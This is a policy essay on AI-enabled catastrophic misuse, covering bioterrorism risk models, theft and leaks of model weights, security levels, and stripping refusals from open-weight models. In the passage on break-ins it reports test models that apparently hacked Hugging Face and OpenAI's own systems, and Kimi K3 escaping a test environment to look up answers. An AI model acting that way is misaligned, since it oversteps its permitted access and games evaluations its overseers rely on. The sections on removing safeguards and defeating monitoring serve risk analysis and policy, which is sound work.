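Civilisation's chance of survival depends on how the risk is spread among actors, as well as on the average risk. If two actors each have a 50% chance of using the means in a given year, civilisation has a 25% chance of surviving that year. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is the same, but the chance of survival falls to 9%. This effect almost disappears when the probabilities are tiny. If half of the 180,000 actors would never use the means and the other half were twice as likely to use them as before, the yearly chance of survival would change by about one part in a billion.

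Sotos illustrates the point by adding one actor who is certain to use the means, which brings median survival to zero. But adding that person also multiplies the average *P* by about 57, which would by itself cut the median from 39 years to about eight months. The example therefore mostly shows the effect of a higher average.

Uncertainty about a single *P* that everyone shares has the opposite effect and raises the average chance of survival. Suppose *P* is equally likely to be zero or one in five million, which still averages one in ten million. The chance of surviving 39 years is 100% in the first case and 25% in the second. The average is 62.5%, compared with 50% if *P* were known to be one in ten million. It is higher because the chance of survival drops steeply at first as *P* rises and then levels off, so the gain if *P* is zero outweighs the loss if it is one in five million. Since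 nobody knows the average value of *P*, an analyst who accounts for that uncertainty can't treat Sotos's figures as a best case. In this example, though, there is still an even chance that the worse case is the true one.

### People who seek the means

The model treats people with access as a random sample, but people may acquire a capability because they mean to use it. Suppose ten such people join Sotos's 180,000 scientists, and each has a one in 100 chance per year of acting. On average, the scientists produce 0.018 uses a year and the ten newcomers produce 0.1. The median time to first use falls from 39 years to about six, although *E*, the number of people with access, has hardly changed.

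Adding a million people who would never use the means would make *E* more than six times as large without affecting survival. The risk depends on *E* × *P*, the expected number of uses per year, which depends on how many members of the apocalyptic residual have access. A barrier that deters only casual or curious people can therefore reduce *E* enormously with almost no effect on the danger. Stopping a few determined people can greatly reduce the danger even if *E* barely changes.

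Selection can also make people with access safer than average. Most biologists chose the subject for ordinary reasons, and years of training give colleagues time to notice if something is wrong. But specialists are more aware of what their skills make possible, and they have a better chance of succeeding at an attack. Bruce Ivins had both the long training and the specialist skills, and if the FBI was right that he sent the anthrax letters, the supervision at his laboratory did not stop him.

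### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, provides a more detailed calculation. It estimates the risk that one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, use an engineered virus to cause an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who could also do so in the real world without being stopped, the rate at which such people try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

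Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. Where a cell below has two figures, the second applies if a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus, and if AI also helps such graduates write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
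|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Of those, could also succeed in practice | About 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

Righetti ran the calculation many thousands of times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Without the AI capabilities, about 89,000 people could succeed, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, and expected deaths are 2,000 a year. With them, about 981,000 people could succeed, the yearly chance is about 1%, and expected deaths are 14,000 a year. In both scenarios, a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and the average death toll is 2.5 million. If AI or other tools also helped people find more dangerous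 viruses, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to 1.3% and expected deaths to 52,000 a year.

Expected deaths could be anywhere from 146 to 35,000 a year without the AI capabilities, and from about 1,000 to 305,000 a year with the first two.

Today, PhDs are a minority of the people who could succeed, but they account for most of the expected attacks because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try as other graduates. In the AI scenario, graduates without doctorates account for more of the expected attacks than PhDs do. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches a similar result by a different method, modelling an attack as a chain of steps. When there are many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

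Righetti's figures imply about one attempted release per century by someone able to carry it out, or a yearly rate of roughly one in ten million per capable person. Sotos assumed the same *P* in the 39-year case. Their conclusions differ so much because Sotos assumes that every use ends civilisation, while Righetti assumes that four releases in five fail to cause an epidemic and that the average epidemic kills about 0.03% of the world's population. GovAI's model is therefore about mass casualties and does not estimate the risk of extinction.

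### How good the inputs are

Righetti drew the inputs from census and education data, case studies of past plots, comparisons with events such as mass shootings and attempts to assassinate American presidents, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The evidence is strongest for the number of people and the deadliness of epidemics, and weakest for how many people would try, where the survey answers alone span several orders of magnitude.

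Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, based on past plots and on how long people keep to diets and resolutions. Of those who would put in one month, about 8% would still be working after a year. In the survey, forecasters expected most successes among science and engineering graduates to come from people who kept going for at least a year. An AI model would therefore increase the risk most by helping novices succeed within their first three to six months, before most of them quit.

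Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with the AI capabilities. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than the larger survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which did not show people Righetti's estimates. The median expert in that survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities. These figures cover more causes than GovAI's but only larger epidemics, so they support little more than the order of magnitude of GovAI's estimate.

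The Active Site trial tested the assumption about laboratory skill by having novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI. GovAI's threshold requires AI to add ten percentage points, but the mid-2025 models used in the trial added nothing measurable. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. Experts' estimates of laboratory success, which feed into GovAI's model, may therefore have been too high for the AI models of that time.

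The same forecasters expected that if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the yearly risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Risk rises much more steeply with skill in GovAI's scenario, partly because the forecasters also counted laboratory accidents, which better-informed terrorists would not affect.

AI already helps novices far more with work on a computer than with physical steps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that even a very large gain of this kind may not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical steps remain hard. That is true of the absolute chance, but the relative increase could still be large, as in the earlier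 example with five obstacles.

In GovAI's AI scenario, Righetti changes skill and also doubles the rate at which people without doctorates try, reasoning that more people attempt what they expect to work. If that rate stayed the same, the inputs would give a yearly risk of about 0.7%, so roughly half of the increase depends on an assumption about behaviour that trials of laboratory skill can't test. Models of cybercrime also suggest that AI affects several factors at once. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, no single factor dominated the increase in risk.

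Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson object that the focus on lone virus-makers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined", in a passage quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Righetti chose to model individuals because they are the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. He suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk. His model excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the clearest historical case of a group that tried, because more than five people worked on its weapons.

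### What each route changes

The four routes to an AI model without working safeguards affect different parts of these calculations, but none directly changes how many people want a catastrophe.

Theft and leaks change how many people have access. A government that steals a model and guards it well adds one actor to *E*, while a leak could add thousands. Selection is likely to be strong among the first people to get a stolen model, because they went to some trouble for it. Most of them, though, would probably want money or a commercial advantage.

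Removing an AI model's refusals changes what people can do with weights they already have. In GovAI's risk model, this would raise their chances of success in the laboratory and in practice, to the extent that the refusals had been withholding useful help. If someone publishes the altered copy, more people also gain access, because they no longer need the skill to alter the AI model themselves.

Someone who sabotages oversight of a closed model could give all its users access to dangerous help at once, including users who had done nothing to get it. If the saboteur disables monitoring instead, the main effect is that attackers are more likely to succeed, because the developer no longer notices those it would have reported or cut off.

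A reckless release widens access the most. Nearly everyone who downloads the model will be harmless, so the average *P* may be very low, but anyone in the apocalyptic residual with a suitable computer can also download it. Publicity about what the model can do might also persuade more people in that group to try, as Righetti assumes.

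## Stolen or leaked model weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets a copy whose only safeguards are its trained refusals. The copy runs without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't recall it.

Much of a model's protection can lie outside its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a company document, Anthropic's 2026 models Claude Fable 5, which is widely available, and Claude Mythos 5, which is invitation-only, have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

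### What a thief would still lack

An actor who obtains model weights still needs suitable computers to run them. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes the company's model weights as taking up several terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, a common type in AI data centres, has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least two servers. Each costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting them is much cheaper, but the company that owns them can then identify the customer.

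A thief would also lack the software that the developer built around the model, the engineers who know how to run it well, and any later improvements. Missing those improvements would matter less to someone who wanted advice on a biological weapon than to a rival company, whose stolen product would soon be out of date, because the underlying biology changes slowly.

Stolen weights are more useful to a small group than research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. But a group that learned them would still have to pay to train a model, while a group that stole weights would have one the developer had already paid to train.

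### RAND's five security levels

Protection of model weights is usually measured against *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also estimated which methods would be feasible for attackers with different resources, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

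| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic good practice, such as keeping software up to date |
| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | The standard security of a well-run technology company |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider; about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million | Few copies, on closely watched systems that few people can reach, and a programme to detect disloyal staff |
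| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state; about 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Much stricter isolation of the weights, and tighter checks on people, buildings and equipment |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states; about 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, specially designed hardware and help from governments |

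In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres.

The scale ranks attackers by resources and skill, not by motive. Aum Shinrikyo had enough money for an operation of the third or fourth kind, but its biological programme showed that money helps little without the right experience. No known omnicidal group has come close to the skills described in the last two rows.

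### What developers say they can stop

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states. Anthropic, which has described its own security in unusual detail, protects its most capable models under its own ASL-3 standard, which is different from RAND's SL3.

According to the February report, ASL-3 should make theft hard for most attackers, including criminal gangs, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders. It defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition is based on access rather than skill, a fairly ordinary engineer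 could qualify.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the same exclusions six months later, and in it the company admits that no frontier developer can stop such attackers. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it is adding computing sites whose security varies and its adversaries are improving faster than its defences. Better safeguards against misuse through accounts also give attackers more reason to steal the weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary on the August document, thezvi calls the exclusion of states "No good".

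Some of Anthropic's controls slow a thief down. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and the network limits how fast data can leave. If a connection allowed one megabyte per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Such limits are useful even against insiders, but the public can't judge how well they work because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten listed controls and did not say which six.

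In May 2025, Anthropic widened its insider exclusion, which had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. According to the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft. Because relatively few employees could steal the weights, the company concluded that they do not significantly affect the risk.

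That argument is sound if each thief keeps the copy private. But an insider who published the weights would give an unguarded model to the large numbers of people that the company worries about. The release would be permanent, whereas a developer can repair a jailbreak. The small number of employees makes a leak less likely, but it does not limit how many people could use the model afterwards.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter than its own practice. For AI that could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers also guard against malicious insiders, with controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. It says it can't commit to these standards on its own, because a company that paused to meet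 them might fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that the company had begun two "moonshot" research projects by April, as part of a plan to find unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends about SL2 for a model that could substantially help a novice with a CBRN weapon, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. This order makes sense if the likely thieves are states and competitors, who would want the research models most, but it offers less protection against a leak to someone who wants a CBRN weapon. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also requires stronger security for more dangerous models, but does not use RAND's levels. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and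 OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it serves outsiders through an online interface so that the weights "remain controlled".

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. By then a leaked copy could have spread widely. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident, even if no one was hurt. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

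The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must report a serious security breach, such as stolen weights, within five days. The code waives its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, on the reasonable view that a thief would gain little from stealing it.

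### Leaks and break-ins so far

The two best-known leaks of model weights came from people the developer or its customers had trusted. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread faster than Meta's takedown requests could remove them. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

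There is no sign that either leaker wanted to hurt anyone, and the models were too weak to help much with a catastrophe. Both cases are also imperfect guides to a leak from a frontier laboratory today, because Meta and Mistral had deliberately given copies to outsiders. But they show that someone who already has the file can leak it without great technical skill.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. Several later incidents involved other kinds of unauthorised access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The key worked for about two weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview, a model the company was keeping from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic says that it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that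 nobody reached the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* apparently describes the same breach and reports that unauthorised users reached the model on the day of its limited release.

The August report also disclosed a much larger lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's outside vendors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology, in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of anything they would have caught. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse. The company took eleven months to notice the configuration error, which gave far more people access to a less protected model than most thefts would. Anthropic could reverse the error, unlike a theft, because the weights had never left its control.

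AI systems can now carry out break-ins themselves. In July 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), OpenAI said that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. No human thief directed the attack, but it matters for human theft because RAND's levels are based on the assumption that a difficult operation takes many skilled people. If AI can do much of their work, Anthropic's figure of about ten highly capable non-state groups may soon be too low.

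Companies can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports US agencies' warning that six China-based companies had done this on a huge scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Those companies presumably want better products, but a distilled model can have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it.

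### Thieves and their motives

The groups most able to steal frontier weights have little reason to want human extinction. A state would want a military or economic advantage and a criminal gang would want money, so neither would benefit from a catastrophe that destroyed its territory or its customers. A state would also probably guard its copy closely, to deny others the same advantage.

The actors who have wanted to cause a catastrophe have mostly been individuals and small groups without the skill to steal model weights. Someone like Guy Edward Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, would be at the bottom of RAND's scale of attacker capability. Three other routes are more plausible for such a person.

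One way to get the weights is to be an insider. Suppose 10,000 people (an invented number) across the frontier companies and their suppliers could access them. If omnicidal intent is as common among these people as the earlier estimate suggested for the world, between one in 20 million and one in 17,000, the expected number of such insiders is between 0.0005 and 0.6. The true figure would be lower if employers screen such people out, and higher if such people seek out these jobs. Aum recruited trained scientists, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked in a secure government laboratory, so the possibility of such an insider is hard to dismiss. Such an insider might also tamper with a model instead of stealing it.

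A leaker is more likely to be motivated by ideology than by a wish for everyone to die, because far more people believe that powerful software should be free or that no company should control it. Such a leaker might expect to do good. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks suggest that people will sometimes publish weights without wanting to cause harm, although tighter controls should make this rarer at a company that doesn't share its weights with outsiders.

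The remaining way to get the weights is from someone else who stole them. Criminal gangs often publish stolen data when a victim refuses to pay, and a gang that did this with weights would give the model to people whose aims it did not share. Anthropic includes this possibility in its threat model but considers it unlikely. The thief would have to make the model widely available without the company finding out and shutting it down.

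Anthropic's confidence seems better founded when a stolen model is offered as a hosted service than when it is shared as a file. A website that ran the model for paying users would need expensive machines in a known place, and authorities could close it if its host country cooperated. Meta learned about the LLaMA leak almost at once and still could not stop people from sharing the files. The main obstacle for someone who downloaded a stolen frontier model would be running it, which would exclude many lone actors today but not a group with a few wealthy supporters.

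### Whether anyone needs to steal

A would-be attacker may have no reason to steal a model when others are free. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. In the September 2026 tests described in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, open-weight models were behind the frontier on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks but "often still capable of concerning levels" of performance. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats GLM 5.3, an openly available model, as equal to Mythos 5, though this is the blogger's opinion.

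This argument is convincing for most people with omnicidal intent. Downloading a public model is legal in most places, attracts no attention and takes no special skill, while a failed theft could put them in prison before they start on their main plot. Someone willing to spend years buying chemicals, as Bartkus's accomplice allegedly did, can also wait for open-weight models to catch up.

The argument is weaker when a few months matter. Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos models partly so that defenders could use them to fix important software first. A theft during the delay would have given attackers the same models before the fixes were finished. Leading labs also have models stronger than any they sell. Anthropic disclosed one in the August report, which it calls Model 2, and thezvi thinks its theft would be "extremely bad". A thief who took an unreleased model would be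 further ahead of the public than the gap between released models suggests.

The argument also assumes that companies will keep publishing the weights of increasingly capable models. If they stopped once a model could substantially help a novice build a biological weapon, public models would stay below that threshold, and stolen weights could become the only copies above it outside a developer's control. A leak could then give an attacker a capability they might never have got by waiting, instead of just saving them a few months.

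## Removing refusals from open-weight models

Most people who want a model without safeguards would download one rather than steal one. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the only protection left is what the developer trained into the weights. Outsiders have removed that protection from many models, often for very little money.

### Why refusals come off

A model learns most of what it knows before refusal training starts. Refusal training changes which requests the model will answer, but the knowledge needed to answer the others stays in the weights. Someone who alters the weights can therefore undo the refusals without having to teach the model anything.

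Developers have also tried to make a finished model forget dangerous material. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that attempts to remove dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead of erasing it, and that a little further training can bring it back. Their guide is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

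Tse and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training on harmless data weakens refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to read scans might unintentionally make it less safe. They also cite evidence that removing refusals increases dangerous ability more in larger models than in smaller ones.

### Altered copies in circulation

In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of publicly available models that people had deliberately altered to remove safeguards at about 7,000. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that people have stripped safeguards from large open-weight models within days of publication, and that researchers have also stripped them from a model with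 a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

These counts are a poor measure of danger. Many of the copies must be variants of the same few models, and many people want fewer refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction. But a single good copy of a dangerous model would be enough for an attacker. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a model developer's, and point out that less skilled actors can download what more skilled ones have made.

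The Tech Against Terrorism pilot tested two altered models of this kind, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Third parties had made both, and anyone could download them at the time. Two models are a small sample, and the percentages measure how often the models complied, not how good the answers were. Hadley wants future tests to score compliance and answer quality separately, because a model that complies but answers badly poses a different problem from one that answers well.

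### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own best methods to remove the model's refusals and then train it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

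Removing the refusals worked almost completely. The altered model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general ability.

The researchers then asked whether the altered model was dangerous in absolute terms, and whether it added much to what people could already download. To answer the first question, they compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored about the same as o3 on outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

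Training the model to hack achieved little. The altered model still scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most of the altered model's failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, that extra training in hacking did not fix.

OpenAI researchers compared the original and altered versions of gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers to see what releasing the model would add. The altered version was generally the most capable in biology, though often by a small margin, and on most tests at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability available to the public but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI published the model partly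 because of that finding.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers altered only their own model. Rival models would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the study may overstate what gpt-oss added. It may also understate the worst case, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and a better-funded attacker could have taught the model material that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI also judged its own model by its own thresholds. The result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger open-weight models of late 2026.

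In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI tried to remove the safeguards from its own widely used model and published the results. This is a clear counterexample to Hadley's July 2026 statement that he was "not aware of a single major open-weight release" whose developer had done so. A narrower version of his complaint holds up better. The study measured what the model could do once its refusals were gone, but did not try to measure how much effort a modestly equipped attacker would need to remove them. Nor did such testing become standard practice. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

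### What testers have learned about Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot put it online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

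One test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows an ability to attack small, weakly protected systems, since the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. On a set of 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.

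K3's refusals did not stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker would have had few refusals to remove before using it for hacking. The assessment does not show how K3 would respond to requests about biological or chemical weapons, or how well it would work after someone altered it.

Evidence since the weights came out has filled few of these gaps. UK AISI had said it would test K3 again once the weights were public, but it appears not to have published a result. In August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported an American security firm's claim that K3 had broken out of a British government test environment. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), K3 did so to look up a test's answers online. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have been involved in similar incidents.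 These incidents affect how far anyone can trust test results, but they aren't evidence of how durable K3's refusals are.

An audit by Anzen Research, a little-known group, found that some of K3's apparent refusals came from filters run by the company hosting the model. Those filters would not apply to anyone running K3 on their own machines. The source is weak, but the finding is plausible, and it suggests that testing a model through an online service can make its published weights look safer than they are.

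### Filtering the training data

If developers cannot reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a model, they can try to keep the model from learning it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material related to biological threats out of a model's pre-training data. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile further training as defences added afterwards, with no significant loss of performance elsewhere. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

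This is the most encouraging technical result in the field, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge the model lacks. But the defences it outperformed usually fail after a small amount of further training, so a tenfold improvement over them may not be a strong barrier. Casper, who worked on the study, calls it a proof of concept.

Filtering also does not protect against information that a user supplies. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous material that it finds in a search or that someone pastes into a conversation. An attacker with the right documents could still get the model to explain them at length.

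Some abilities are hard to remove by filtering training data. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better on a whole scientific field than on a narrow topic, and that it doesn't give a model lasting good behaviour, such as a habit of refusing. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking software is to defending it. The advice on secrecy and planning that most models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot gave freely is probably another example, since it draws on ordinary knowledge that no developer would want to remove.

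It is also unclear how well the method works in very large models, which may piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biological data in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had this treatment. Halving is much milder than removal, so the result does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, but it shows that a developer can report having reduced dangerous data without having made the model noticeably less capable.

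Moonshot ran a more open trial in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The paper *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot then removed security-related material from the later stages of training and compared versions of the model on its own test of real software flaws.

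| Model | Flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The cuts prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Maier praises Moonshot for publishing the comparison, which few developers do, but points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone will be able to download, and that outsiders cannot check a company's private test. The result also doesn't fairly test filtering at its best, because the new model started with whatever K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top.

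### What still limits an altered model

Removing refusals can damage a model. Hadley reports that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models, and that versions without refusals can perform measurably worse or behave differently in unrelated ways. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss kept its ability, but OpenAI's own engineers did the work. An amateur's version might be less reliable, and a user without expertise would struggle to notice its errors. Confident wrong answers could waste months of a difficult biological project. This protection disappears once a competent team publishes a good version, and people who share altered models have a strong incentive to compete on quality.

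Size is a firmer obstacle, because few individuals own machines that could run a model like K3. Tse and colleagues therefore think that, for the largest open-weight models, the danger from tampering comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that even Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. But serving a single user takes far less capacity, and a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could have bought or rented enough.

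Hadley calls a model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because someone else could supply the hardware. A company in a permissive country could run a model stripped of its refusals and sell access to anyone with an account. That company might be breaking no law, whereas someone running a stolen model would have to hide from its owner. Access could also be cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with a closed model of similar ability.

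The operator of a hosted service could read a plotter's requests, and police could seize the records, so someone planning mass murder might reasonably prefer a weaker model run at home. Models that can run at home are improving too. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High level.

### The case for open release

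Hardly anyone who studies these risks wants to end open release. Hadley, who considers removable safeguards a strategic threat, also describes capable open-weight models as "a considerable good". Casper thinks such models may be necessary for any good future with AI.

One reason to release model weights is that outsiders can check the model. A researcher with the weights can look for hidden flaws, test the developer's claims about the model, and study how it reaches its answers, which an online service seldom allows. Much of the work on making safeguards last depends on this access. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, came from researchers outside the large companies.

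Open-weight models also make their users less dependent on a supplier. A government can run one under its own laws, and nobody can withdraw or change it overnight. If a language has too few potential customers to interest a large company, its speakers can adapt a model themselves. Security teams can use one to search their own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone else. Moonshot makes this argument for publishing K3.1 Pro, pointing to old software that rarely gets a security review.

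The broadest argument for open release is that it spreads control of the most capable AI. If only a few companies or governments had that control, everyone else would depend on their good conduct. But open release also spreads control to dangerous people. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on whether a handful of powerful actors abusing their position is a greater danger than one of a great many weak actors causing a catastrophe.

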